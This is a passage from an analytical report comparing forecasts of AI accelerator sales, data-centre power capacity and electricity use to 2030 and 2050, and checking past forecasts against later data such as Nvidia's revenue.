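The gap arises mainly because the IEA has AI's electricity use tripling by 2030, while the AI Futures Project has capacity growing tenfold. Their starting points are fairly close, since AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, which corresponds to 24 GW of capacity at 75% load, compared with 30 GW in Europe 2031. The assumed load cannot account for the gap, because 300 GW would still use 1,260 TWh at 48% of capacity, the average for all data centres in the IEA's Base Case.

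The IEA's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer if measured in chips. If annual shipments start at 11 million in 2025 and grow 2.2-fold by 2030, as the IEA expects, makers will ship about 90 million accelerators from 2026 to 2030. At 2 kW each, those chips would need 180 GW of data-centre capacity, compared with 300 GW in the AI Futures Project's forecast. But the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to draw an average of only 53 GW in 2030, or less than 600 W for each of the 90 million chips.

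The IEA's figure may be so low because it starts from fewer shipments, or expects many accelerators to go into data centres that it does not class as AI-focused. It may also assume that chips spend much of their time well below full power. Assuming low power per chip would be harder to defend, since the IEA itself expects the power density of AI servers to rise fourfold between 2025 and 2027.

The IEA's Base Case is probably too low for AI. Its 465 TWh for 2030 corresponds to 71 GW of capacity at 75% load. If accelerators cost $15 billion per gigawatt, SemiAnalysis's November spending forecast would add 26 GW in 2026 and 42 GW in 2027. That would raise AI capacity from the existing 30 GW to 98 GW, passing the IEA's 2030 level about three years early. Some of those chips would sit unused until buildings and power were ready, but the delays would have to last years for the two forecasts to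 agree.

The IEA defends its Base Case by arguing that shortages of memory, electrical equipment and grid connections will slow the industry. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and in the Base Case that growth averages only half as much. Spending does not yet show such a slowdown. The five technology companies that the IEA tracks spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend 75% more in 2026.

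Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) and the IEA use much the same method, building their estimates from equipment shipments, but get different results for the United States. LBNL's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The IEA's 2025 forecast was 426 TWh, according to *AI data center energy in 2026*, a comparison of the main energy forecasts by the researcher Mytton.

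Comparing the two in the same unit requires a figure for total American electricity use. LBNL's previous report forecast that data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the total, which implies a total of about 4,850 TWh. At that level, LBNL's 11.8% is 570 TWh, a third more than the IEA's figure. Even the bottom of LBNL's range, 460 TWh, is higher than the IEA's figure. LBNL published its estimate more than a year after the IEA did, so it could use newer shipment plans. Mytton considers the main forecasts credible but points out that they all rely on proxies, such as shipments, project pipelines and assumed loads.

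### Limits, AI progress and commercial interests

Forecasters also disagree about what will limit the industry's growth. The AI Futures Project's lower forecast reflects the supply of EUV tools, according to Europe 2031. SemiAnalysis's cuts reflect how much AI companies can earn and borrow, and the IEA's Base Case includes bottlenecks in chips and power. AMD's presentation gives no limit.

A forecast that models only one of these limits may be too high, because another may be tighter. In December, SemiAnalysis expected companies to add 38 GW in 2028, below the average of 54 GW a year needed to reach a stock of 300 GW. If funding stays that limited, the world will probably fall short of 300 GW even if chip factories could supply it. If AI revenue recovers, factory capacity becomes the better basis for a forecast.

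Beliefs about AI progress influence these figures less than one might expect. The AI Futures Project is known for its scenarios of very rapid progress, but Europe 2031 notes that the group's compute forecast relies on public information about the supply chain and does not depend on those scenarios. The fall from 435 GW to 300 GW therefore does not necessarily mean that the group has become more doubtful about AI.

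Progress in AI still matters indirectly. A forecast based on factory capacity assumes that somebody will buy the chips, and more capable models could bring in the revenue to pay for them by creating new uses. But SemiAnalysis now thinks better models no longer reliably earn more money, according to 金融界. A forecaster can therefore expect rapid progress in AI but only modest growth in chip sales.

Commercial interest is easiest to see at AMD. Morgan says optimism about such growth curves is part of Su's job. Investors also reward that optimism. AMD's shares rose more than 6% in September 2026 after the company raised its estimate of the 2030 AI chip market to $2 trillion and said its data centre revenue could roughly double in 2027, according to SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion*.

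The $2 trillion forecast may cover more than accelerators. In July, AMD gave a figure of about $2 trillion for all the computing chips it could sell in 2030, including server processors and chips for PCs and embedded devices. If the September figure covers only accelerators, the market would have to grow 58% a year from 2025, compared with the 48% implied by AMD's July chart.

Even so, a forecaster's commercial interest does not reliably predict whether its forecast is high or low. In early November, SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors and does not make chips, was forecasting more than AMD had in July. Omdia, which sells research to the same industry, published the lowest forecast.

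## How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasts of accelerator sales made since 2022 have so far been too low, even those from AMD, which had a commercial reason to predict high sales. Some forecasters underestimated how much companies were already buying, and most expected growth to slow sooner than it did. Forecasts made in 1999 of the internet's electricity use were just as wrong, but they were too high.

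Forecasts can be checked against Nvidia's accounts, which don't depend on analysts' estimates. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026, $89.0 billion for the July quarter and $107.6 billion for the October quarter, a total of $272 billion. By Nvidia's calculation, the October figure was 110% higher than a year earlier. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres again account for 93% of the total, their revenue for the four quarters will be about $393 billion. This includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, so Nvidia's accelerator sales are somewhat lower.

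### Omdia and TechInsights

In an earlier edition of its forecast, apparently from 2024, Omdia expected sales of AI chips for data centres to reach $78 billion in 2024 and $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026. In August 2025, Omdia put 2024 sales at $123 billion, 81% of its old figure for 2029, and expected $207 billion in 2025.

Omdia made two separate errors. The old forecast implied growth of 14% a year. Applying that rate to the corrected 2024 figure gives

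$123 billion × 1.14⁵ = $237 billion in 2029

so the low starting point explains much of the problem. But sales nearly reached that level in 2025, so the growth rate was also far too low. Omdia had argued that the largest models had stopped growing in 2021 and that developers were turning to smaller, more efficient ones. It was right that Google's TPUs would gain importance and that inference would grow, but greater efficiency did not hold back total sales.

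Omdia's revision raised forecast sales but lowered the forecast growth rate to 6.7% a year. In its current financial year, Nvidia alone will probably pass the new 2030 forecast of $286 billion. Even if a quarter of its data centre revenue came from networking and other equipment, the remaining $295 billion would exceed that forecast.

TechInsights, another market research firm, started from a similar sales figure but expected much faster growth. Its *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* (2025) put the market at $142 billion in 2024 and $224 billion in 2025, and forecast more than $500 billion in 2029 and more than $700 billion in 2030. Like Omdia, TechInsights includes ordinary processors with AI circuits.

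It gave an annual growth rate of 32%, which fits its 2030 figure only if the growth starts in 2024:

- from 2024: $142 billion × 1.32⁶ = $751 billion
- from 2025: $224 billion × 1.32⁵ = $898 billion

Growth of 32% in 2026 would take the market to $296 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that accelerators alone will reach $392 billion that year, a third more. The market could therefore pass $500 billion in 2027, two years earlier than TechInsights forecast.

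Sales in the second quarter of 2025 came to $48 billion, slightly less than TechInsights had forecast three months earlier, because American restrictions on exports to China lasted longer than it had assumed.

### AMD's successive forecasts

AMD has published increasingly large market forecasts since 2023, but it has also moved the target year. The table draws on AMD's July 2026 presentation and on accounts of its earlier events from Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*, Futurum and The American Bazaar.

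| When AMD published it | Target year | Size of market | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2023 | 2027 | $150 billion | 50% growth a year from $30 billion |
| December 2023 | 2027 | $400 billion | about 70% growth a year from $45 billion |
| By mid-2025 | 2028 | $500 billion | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | $1 trillion | AI data centres, possibly more than accelerators |
| July 2026 | 2030 | $1.4 trillion | more than 45% growth a year from about $200 billion |

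The December 2023 revision is the easiest to interpret because the target year stayed the same. AMD had raised its estimate of the 2023 market by half since June, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023). With the old growth rate, the new starting point would have given

$45 billion × 1.5⁴ = $228 billion in 2027

The rest of the increase to $400 billion came from faster assumed growth.

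AMD's 2023 forecast that sales would reach $400 billion in 2027 was too low, though Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) treated it as strikingly high. Steady growth from $45 billion in 2023 to $400 billion in 2027 would have meant sales of $134 billion in 2025 and $232 billion in 2026. AMD now puts 2025 sales at about $200 billion, and SemiAnalysis estimates that 2026 sales will be close to $400 billion, a year earlier than AMD forecast.

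The later revisions were smaller than the headline figures suggest. When AMD doubled its forecast from $500 billion to $1 trillion, it also moved the target year from 2028 to 2030. If sales grow at a constant annual rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030, they reach about $525 billion in 2028, 5% more than AMD's earlier forecast for that year. The July 2026 forecast of $1.4 trillion was a larger change, since the same calculation gives about $640 billion for 2028.

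AMD's earlier forecasts were too low, but that doesn't show that the $1.4 trillion forecast is also too low. To reach it, sales would have to grow 37% a year from SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimate, which is already almost nine times 2023 sales.

### BCG's model of supply and demand

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), published by BCG's research institute, examined whether generative AI would cause a lasting chip shortage. In their model, they assumed high demand and moderate supply. They estimated that running generative AI models would take about 34% of the world's AI computing supply in 2028, and concluded that computing would probably remain affordable and widely available.

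For 2028, the model assumed that

- 20% of small businesses, 20% of government bodies and 30% of large companies use generative AI substantially
- each of their employees has one AI agent, which uses 2 million tokens a day
- agents run on models with 3 trillion active parameters, and people's own requests on models with 5 trillion
- consumers add about 15% to the demand from organisations, in line with Microsoft Office's split of revenue.

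These assumptions gave total demand of about 2 × 10³⁰ operations in 2028, compared with modelled supply of about 4 × 10³⁰. The rounded totals imply that demand would use closer to half of supply than 34%, but either share leaves plenty of spare capacity.

The assumed supply looks reasonable so far. It equals the output of about 130 million H100s running all year at 50% of their peak 8-bit speed. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, it will pass 130 million in early 2028.

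The demand estimate contains two large errors that pull in opposite directions. Agents account for most of the demand, so the number of tokens follows roughly from the size of the models they use:

1. Operations per token: 2 × 3 trillion = 6 × 10¹².
2. Tokens per year: 2 × 10³⁰ ÷ 6 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10¹⁷.
3. Tokens per month: 3.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 12 = 28 quadrillion.

Exponential View, the research group that Azhar founded, estimates that token use reached 35 quadrillion in February 2026, already above the model's "bullish" level for 2028. The lower estimate, about 13 quadrillion a month, is almost half of the 2028 level.

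Models, however, appear to be much smaller than Azhar and colleagues assumed. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, about a hundredth of the number they assumed for agents. The largest closed models may activate many more, but their developers don't publish the number. Processing 35 quadrillion tokens a month with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes only about 4% of the arithmetic in BCG's 2028 scenario.

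Even so, chips were scarce in 2026. The model failed to predict this partly because it compared only one use of accelerators with the whole supply, which also has to serve training, research and social media feeds. At the end of 2025, the leading developers used at most half of the accelerators in operation. If half of their computing went to inference, as OpenAI's did, their inference took at most about a quarter of the total. BCG's share of 34% for 2028 could therefore be roughly right even if its conclusion about scarcity is wrong.

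Azhar and colleagues thought energy was more likely than chips to limit AI. They estimated electricity use as if all the work ran on Nvidia's A100. Its successor, the H100, performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations per watt, and newer chips are more efficient still, so the estimate overstated the energy constraint.

### AI 2027's forecast for 2025 and 2026

AI 2027's compute forecast is easier to check because it gives figures for the end of each year. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's data. The 2026 estimates assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

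| | AI 2027, April 2025 | Estimate from later data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024, H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| Production in 2025, H100-equivalents | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Facility power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| Stock at the end of 2026, H100-equivalents | 40 million | about 53 million |
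| Facility power at the end of 2026 | 29 GW | about 57 GW |

Dean's forecast for the stock at the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started with a larger stock than Epoch AI's data show but expected less production in 2025. The stock grew about 2.1-fold that year in Dean's forecast, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The forecast is likely to be about 25% too low by the end of 2026 because its slower growth compounds.

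The two sources define the stock slightly differently. AI 2027 counts only chips with at least a quarter of an H100's processing performance, which excludes Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e. Epoch AI counts both, but they add little computing power. For example, four million chips, each with 0.2 of an H100's performance, would add only 0.8 million H100-equivalents.

The delay between a chip's sale and its installation matters more, because AI 2027 forecasts the computing power available, while Epoch AI counts chips sold. Allowing three months for installation lowers the Epoch AI figure for the end of 2025 to about 16 million, which makes AI 2027's forecast of 18 million slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

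How accurate Dean's forecast looks also depends on when someone checks it. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would have made the forecast look up to 20% too high. That count probably left out most of the last quarter of 2025, when companies bought about 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

The power forecast was much less accurate. Dean forecast 15 GW for 2025, assuming that a facility would need 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent, barely more than the H100 chip draws on its own. Epoch AI's total is 30 GW, or 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. This may be somewhat high, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility and includes chips not yet in use. Multiplying by 2 instead gives 24 GW, and OpenAI's reported rate of 1.1 kW gives 22 GW, both still well above Dean's forecast.

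A utility that relied on AI 2027 would have had a good estimate of computing power but planned for too little electricity. Dean was also right that packaging and memory would be the main constraints in 2025.

### The internet electricity forecasts of 1999

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet was driving up electricity demand. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and all computing and related equipment 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to take half of the grid's output within a decade.

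Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate against measurements of real equipment. Mills had assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 W, but an office computer and monitor drew around 150 W. Koomey's group found that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use about eightfold, so the internet's share of American electricity was around 1%. A fuller count by the laboratory put all office and network equipment at about 2%, or 3% including telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing.

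Most of the error therefore came from the starting point. Going from 13% to 50% takes 3.8-fold growth, and the same 3.8-fold growth from 3% would have given about 12%.

Internet use did grow very fast, but each unit of computing and data came to need far less electricity, so even a perfect forecast of internet traffic could have led to a badly wrong forecast of electricity use. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010, and their consumption stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2017.

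Forecasts of accelerator sales have a firmer starting point because analysts can check them against Nvidia's revenue. But anyone who estimates electricity use from those sales, or chip demand from token counts, could still repeat Mills's mistake.

### Whether past errors can correct new forecasts

The forecasts that can be checked most directly were all too low, and the errors were larger for years further ahead. The first row uses Nvidia's forecast of its total revenue, published with its April-quarter results. Nvidia (2026) reported the outcome in August. The AMD rows assume steady growth to $400 billion in 2027.

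| Forecast | Time ahead | Forecast value | Outcome or latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, July quarter of 2026 | about two months | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | 5% too low |
| AI 2027, stock at the end of 2025 | eight months | 18 million | about 20 million | 10% too low |
| AI 2027, stock at the end of 2026 | 20 months | 40 million | about 53 million | 25% too low |
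| AMD, market in 2025 | two years | $134 billion | about $200 billion | 33% too low |
| AMD, market in 2026 | three years | $232 billion | $392 billion | 41% too low |

The five rows all cover the same boom, and Nvidia's sales dominate every outcome, so they are not independent tests. One unexpected event, the surge in spending on AI after ChatGPT, could have made all of these forecasts too low. The 1999 forecasts, which come from a different boom, were too high. The pattern in the five rows is therefore not a good reason to add, say, half to any forecast for 2029.

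The chip shortage also encouraged upward revisions. Each expansion of factory capacity turned unmet orders into sales, so forecasters who had expected demand to run out had to raise their figures. This effect ends when supply catches up with demand. SemiAnalysis's cuts in late 2026 show that large downward revisions are already possible.

None of the market forecasts from Omdia, TechInsights or AMD has reached its target year yet. If sales exceed a forecast early, the forecast could still prove right, because sales can fall again. If sales reach $726 billion in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expected in December, a fall of 31% by 2029 would bring them to TechInsights' $500 billion. They would have to fall 79% to match Omdia's original $151 billion.

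## Electricity scenarios to 2050

Forecasts to 2050 project how much electricity all data centres will use and almost never count chips, so anyone who wants a number of accelerators has to derive it from that total.

Forecasting chip numbers requires shipment plans, prices and factory capacity, and these aren't available for the 2040s. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has estimated the power demand of American data centres from expected deliveries of AI chips, but only up to 2033, according to Utility Dive (2026). Its outlook to 2050 instead projects electricity use in terawatt-hours. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (June 2026), also avoided server shipments for their long-range projection. They thought a shipment-based forecast would need too many specific assumptions and, if made during a boom, could carry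 the boom's optimism into later decades.

Long-range modellers start instead from income and population, which economists and demographers already project decades ahead. They add assumptions about how digital each economy becomes and how quickly computing gets more efficient. Many of these modellers work on climate policy and need totals to 2050 because warming depends on cumulative emissions. Their models have usually treated data centres as part of commercial buildings, along with shops and offices.

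### The flat years, 2010 to 2017

Modellers can extrapolate from two very different periods in recent history. According to *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025), the world's data centres doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005 and increased it by another 56% by 2010. Consumption then stayed almost flat until about 2017, although demand for digital services grew exponentially. Between 2020 and 2024 it rose from about 270 TWh to 415 TWh, or 11% a year.

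Several efficiency gains coincided in the years when electricity use was flat. Virtualisation software let one server do the work of several. Companies moved their computing out of small server rooms and into large cloud data centres, which used less power for cooling. Chips also did more work per watt.

The industry cannot repeat some of these savings. Cooling and power supply already use so little in the best large data centres that eliminating this overhead would save at most 17%. Future savings have to come mainly from chips and software, and AI use has so far grown faster than those savings. For electricity demand to stay flat again, growth in AI use would have to slow.

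### Fan and colleagues' method

Fan and colleagues used both periods to set limits on future growth. They began with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that climate researchers use as a common set of assumptions about how the world will develop:

- SSP1, Sustainability: green growth
- SSP2, Middle of the Road: income and population mostly follow past trends
- SSP3, Regional Rivalry: nationalism divides the world and growth is slow
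- SSP4, Inequality: gaps within and between countries widen
- SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development: fast, energy-intensive growth

Each pathway comes with projections of income and population. In earlier work, Fan and other researchers used these, together with research spending, to project how digital each region would become, as measured by the United Nations' E-Government Development Index. The index combines telecommunications infrastructure, education and online public services.

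The next step was to estimate how data centre electricity, E, responds to the index, D:

ln(E₂ ÷ E₁) = β × ln(D₂ ÷ D₁) + ε

The subscripts mark the start and end of a period. β is the elasticity, the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1% rise in the index. ε covers everything else that affects a region's electricity use, such as power prices and government policy.

Fan and colleagues estimated β separately for the two periods. For 2010–2017, when efficiency offset growth in use, they averaged the results from two overlapping five-year spans and got −0.5. For 2020–2024, which they extended to 2025 to make another five-year span, they got +7.5. If the index rises by 10% and the regional term is zero, electricity use changes by a factor of

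1.1^(−0.5) = 0.95 or 1.1^7.5 = 2.04

The same digital progress therefore cuts electricity use by 5% under one elasticity and doubles it under the other.

The projection starts from the IEA's regional figures for 2030, which come from a forecast of server shipments. Fan and colleagues then applied the equation step by step to five world regions, holding each region's ε constant. The elasticity of −0.5 gives the lower bound and +7.5 the upper. They placed the central estimate slightly below the midpoint to match the IEA's 2035 forecasts of 700, 1,200 and 1,700 TWh.

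In the middle pathway, SSP2, data centres use about 2,500 TWh in 2050, with a range of 770 to 4,300 TWh. The central figure is about 5% of the world's electricity. Reaching it requires growth of 4.9% a year after 2030, down from nearly 15% a year between 2024 and 2030. Across all five pathways, Fan and colleagues report a range of 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. That range evidently leaves out the pathways' lower bounds, since SSP2's is 770 TWh.

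### Uncertainty within the sector

Fan and colleagues found that comparing pathways, modellers' usual way of representing uncertainty about future energy use, isn't enough for data centres. Changing the pathway changes the result for 2050 by a factor of 2.8 (5,000 ÷ 1,800), while changing the elasticity within SSP2 changes it by a factor of 5.6 (4,300 ÷ 770). A planner who knew future income and population exactly would still not know whether efficiency or use would grow faster.

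In North America and Europe, efficiency and other developments within the industry matter most. The pathway matters more in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, where the industry is younger, because data centres there depend on how quickly incomes rise and people get online.

Treating data centres as ordinary commercial buildings can also produce impossible results. Fan and colleagues project that North American data centres will use about 1,200 TWh in 2050. An established building model gives only 987 TWh for all the region's commercial buildings, which are supposed to include data centres.

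The evidence for the elasticities is the weakest part of the method. Each estimate uses data from a handful of regions over a few years, and Fan and colleagues present them as a way to build scenarios, not as statistical findings. The upper value is very sensitive to small errors in the index. Data centre electricity use rose about 1.8-fold from 2020 to 2025, so an elasticity of 7.5 implies that the index rose by only about 8%. If the true rise was 7%, the elasticity would be 8.7, and a further 20% rise in the index would multiply electricity use by 4.9 instead of 3.9.

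An index of public services and education may also be a poor guide to AI, because a few companies can build far more data centres without any change in how digital a country's government or population is.

### An AI sector in an energy-economy model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, modelled AI separately from other computing. They added an AI sector to GCAM, a model that finds the prices at which supply and demand for energy balance, and ran it for the United States. The sector's electricity use is

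E = S × γ

where S is the number of arithmetic operations performed and γ is the electricity needed per operation, including cooling and other overheads. S grows with income and falls when prices rise. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises S by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in price lowers it by 0.7%. The baseline also holds γ constant, so computing never becomes more efficient.

On these assumptions, AI data centres in the United States use 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10% of the country's electricity. The 2030 figure is high for AI alone, since the IEA's 2025 forecast for all American data centres was 426 TWh.

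| Change to the baseline | Effect on electricity use |
|---|---|
| Price elasticity of −0.2 or −1.2 instead of −0.7 | within 5% of the baseline |
| Income elasticity of 3.5 instead of 2.5 | about 150% higher by mid-century |
| Slow efficiency gains: computing per watt rises about 180% per decade | moderately lower |
| Rapid efficiency gains: computing per watt doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | implausibly low |

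The last row assumes twelve years of rapid gains from 2023. Efficiency would double 5.1 times over that period, making computing 35 times as efficient, so the operations that need 830 TWh in the baseline would need 24 TWh. Kim and colleagues treat this case as a stress test rather than a plausible future.

The figure can be this low because cheaper computing hardly increases use in the model. Kim and colleagues took their price elasticities from studies of internet services and Bitcoin. These probably don't apply to AI agents, which can take on work that nobody would have paid for at earlier prices. Income growth also explains little of the recent demand. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while incomes in rich countries have risen by a few per cent. New abilities and new users explain much more of the growth, but the model has no separate term for either.

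The scenarios' main conclusion is more robust than any single figure in them. Rapid efficiency gains that stop in 2035 can lead to very different electricity use in 2050 than slower gains that continue, because demand keeps growing after efficiency levels off.

### A model with feedback

Özgün and colleagues at the Norwegian risk consultancy DNV use a system dynamics model in which demand, prices, chip production and efficiency influence one another. The model runs from 1980 to 2060 and tracks quantities that build up over time, such as computing capacity and power capacity. It separates AI from general computing and divides chips into four manufacturing generations.

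Nine feedback loops connect these quantities. In one, demand for computing leads to more chip production, experience makes each chip cheaper, and lower prices attract more demand. Another works in the opposite direction: when electricity takes a larger share of revenue, operators buy more efficient chips. Two physical limits restrict construction:

share of planned data centres built = the smaller of (available power ÷ power needed) and (available chips ÷ chips needed)

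If companies want to add 20 GW but the grid can supply only 15 GW, they build 75% of what they planned, however many chips are available.

In the base run, which the paper illustrates mainly with North America, data centres' energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060. Quadrupling over 35 years means growing by 4% a year. At that rate, data centres' global demand would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 1,300 TWh in 2050, roughly half of Fan and colleagues' central estimate.

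When Özgün and colleagues halved the computing performance of new chips in their model, total energy demand fell drastically, even though each calculation took more energy. Doubling performance did not raise energy demand much. This may be because weaker chips make computing so expensive that people use far less of it. In Kim and colleagues' model, slower technical progress instead increases electricity use, because prices in that model have little effect on how much computing people use.

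Some of the model's assumptions already look too cautious. The base run caps grid additions for data centres at 15 GW a year, but the accelerators sold in 2026 need about 26 GW at the facility. If the 15 GW is a worldwide limit, the industry has already passed it. In the model, AI's power capacity overtakes that of general computing only in the 2040s, whereas the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use almost half of all data centre electricity by 2030.

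### Shell and BloombergNEF

Energy companies and market analysts have published higher figures for 2050. Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) introduced the Surge scenario, in which AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of economic growth. Data centres in Surge use 5,000 TWh by 2050, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios*, and technology companies become large energy producers to supply them. Fan and colleagues cite the same total from Shell's 2026 edition but note that the total includes wider IT infrastructure.

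Surge is a scenario, not a forecast, and Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) warns that its scenarios include "events that may only be remotely possible". In another scenario, Archipelagos, countries focus on their own security and the world economy grows more slowly.

BloombergNEF presents its main scenario, which assumes that countries adopt clean technologies where they are cheapest, as the most likely path. In the 2025 edition, it projected that data centres would use 3,700 TWh of electricity in 2050, according to the Italian news site Rinnovabili. In the 2026 edition, it raised this by a quarter to 4,627 TWh, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University's Russian-language summary, *Будущее мировой энергетики до 2050 года*.

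The press release for the 2026 edition appears to contain an error. BloombergNEF (2026) gives data centre demand in 2050 as 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% of the world total, but the same sentence gives their share as a tenth. The tenth fits the rest of the release. Data centres used 500 TWh in 2025, or 1.9% of the total, so the world used about 26,300 TWh. BloombergNEF expects world demand to rise 69% by 2050, to 44,500 TWh, and a tenth of this is 4,450 TWh. The 1,114 TWh figure is probably for a year around 2030.

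The table converts each share into the world total it implies.

| Scenario | Data centres in 2050 | Share of world electricity | Implied world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, middle pathway | 2,500 TWh | 5% | 50,000 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 edition | 3,700 TWh | 8.7% | 42,500 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 edition | 4,627 TWh | 10% | 46,000 TWh |
| Shell, Surge | 5,000 TWh | 8% | 62,500 TWh |

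Data centres use more electricity in Shell's Surge scenario than in BloombergNEF's, but they make up a smaller share of the total because Shell assumes that world electricity use is about a third higher. Shares of world electricity are therefore a poor way to compare data-centre demand in the two scenarios.

BloombergNEF's figure also depends on new power stations. Supplying data centres by 2050 would require around 1,000 GW of large-scale solar, 400 GW of batteries, 370 GW of gas and 110 GW of coal, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF ups BESS forecast as renewables add resilience from fossil fuel price shocks* (2026). These capacities are much larger than the data centres' average draw, partly because solar panels produce much less than their rated power on average.

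### From terawatt-hours to chips

Fan and colleagues' central estimate of 2,500 TWh equals an average draw of 285 GW (2,500 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours). If AI accounts for 70% of it, AI data centres draw about 200 GW. The 70% is an assumption, because none of the scenarios above gives AI's share for 2050. It is somewhat higher than the IEA's figure of nearly half for 2030.

At 2 kW per chip, 200 GW would run 100 million accelerators, about five times as many as the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. If future accelerators need 6 kW each, the same power would run about 33 million. Efficiency affects this count only if it changes the power each chip draws.

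Computing power, however, depends almost entirely on energy efficiency. The next table starts from the 2025 figure of 1.1 kW of facility power per H100-equivalent and applies Kim and colleagues' two rates of improvement. The faster rate, about 34% a year, is also the rate at which leading AI supercomputers have become more efficient.

| Efficiency after 2025 | Improvement by 2050 | Power per H100-equivalent | Stock that 200 GW can run |
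|---|---|---|---|
| No gains | none | 1,100 W | 180 million |
| Slow gains to 2050 | 13× | 84 W | 2.4 billion |
| Fast gains to 2035, then none | 19× | 57 W | 3.5 billion |
| Fast gains to 2050 | about 1,600× | 0.7 W | 300 billion |

The same electricity forecast is therefore compatible with a stock of computing power either 80 times or nearly 10,000 times the 31 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026. The second and third rows give similar results even though efficiency initially rises three times as fast in one of them, so the duration of the gains matters more than their initial rate.

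The last row is the least certain because it requires another 25 years of progress at today's pace, and Özgün and colleagues expect gains from smaller transistors to slow as manufacturers approach physical limits.

### Why some forecasts reach this level by 2030

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 300 GW for 2030 corresponds to about 1,970 TWh for AI alone. Adding the roughly 480 TWh that the IEA expects other data centres to use gives 2,450 TWh, almost exactly what Fan and colleagues project for 2050.

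Most of this 20-year gap comes from the starting point. Fan and colleagues started from the IEA's figure for 2030, about 945 TWh, which is probably too low for AI. Their method multiplies this figure, so any error in it carries through to 2050. If data centres used 2,450 TWh in 2030 and their use then grew by the same proportion as in the middle pathway, they would use about 6,500 TWh in 2050, more than in Shell's Surge.

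AI accounted for only a small part of data centres' electricity use from 2020 to 2024, but its use grew by 50% in 2025. Past growth in the total therefore also understates how fast the total will grow once AI is a large part of it.

BloombergNEF expects American data centres to reach 118 GW in 2030 and use about 12% of the country's electricity (Tom's Hardware, *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW*, 2026; Utility Dive). If the country uses about 4,850 TWh in total, the data centres would run at 56% of capacity on average. At the same average load, the 207 GW that BloombergNEF forecasts for 2033 from chip deliveries would use about 1,000 TWh. That is more than Kim and colleagues' baseline for American AI in 2050, and not far below the 1,200 TWh that Fan and colleagues project for all North American data centres in that year.

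BloombergNEF's forecasts have changed quickly. It now expects 194 GW in the United States in 2035, 83% more than it forecast months earlier.

The lower figures are also plausible. If companies kept buying 38 GW of accelerators a year, SemiAnalysis's December figure for 2028, and each accelerator lasted five years, the stock would level off at 190 GW. All data centres together would then use about 1,700 TWh of electricity a year, slightly below the range Fan and colleagues report for 2050. The climate scenarios are too low if the boom continues into the 2030s, but could be about right if spending levels off and efficiency keeps improving.

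### The world-power ceiling

Another method asks how much computing the world's electricity could support. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, used it as part of an attempt to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050. The ceiling is

operations per second = share of world power ÷ energy per operation

Shiller assumed that AI gets 1% of the roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity the world uses each year. The calculation below supplies the intermediate steps, using the H100's 8-bit speed.

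1. Available power: 300 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 34 GW.
2. Energy per operation: 700 W ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules.
3. Ceiling: 34 GW ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) = about 10²³ operations per second.

That is the combined peak speed of 49 million H100s. The 700 W figure covers only the chip, so including the power used by the rest of the facility halves this upper limit.

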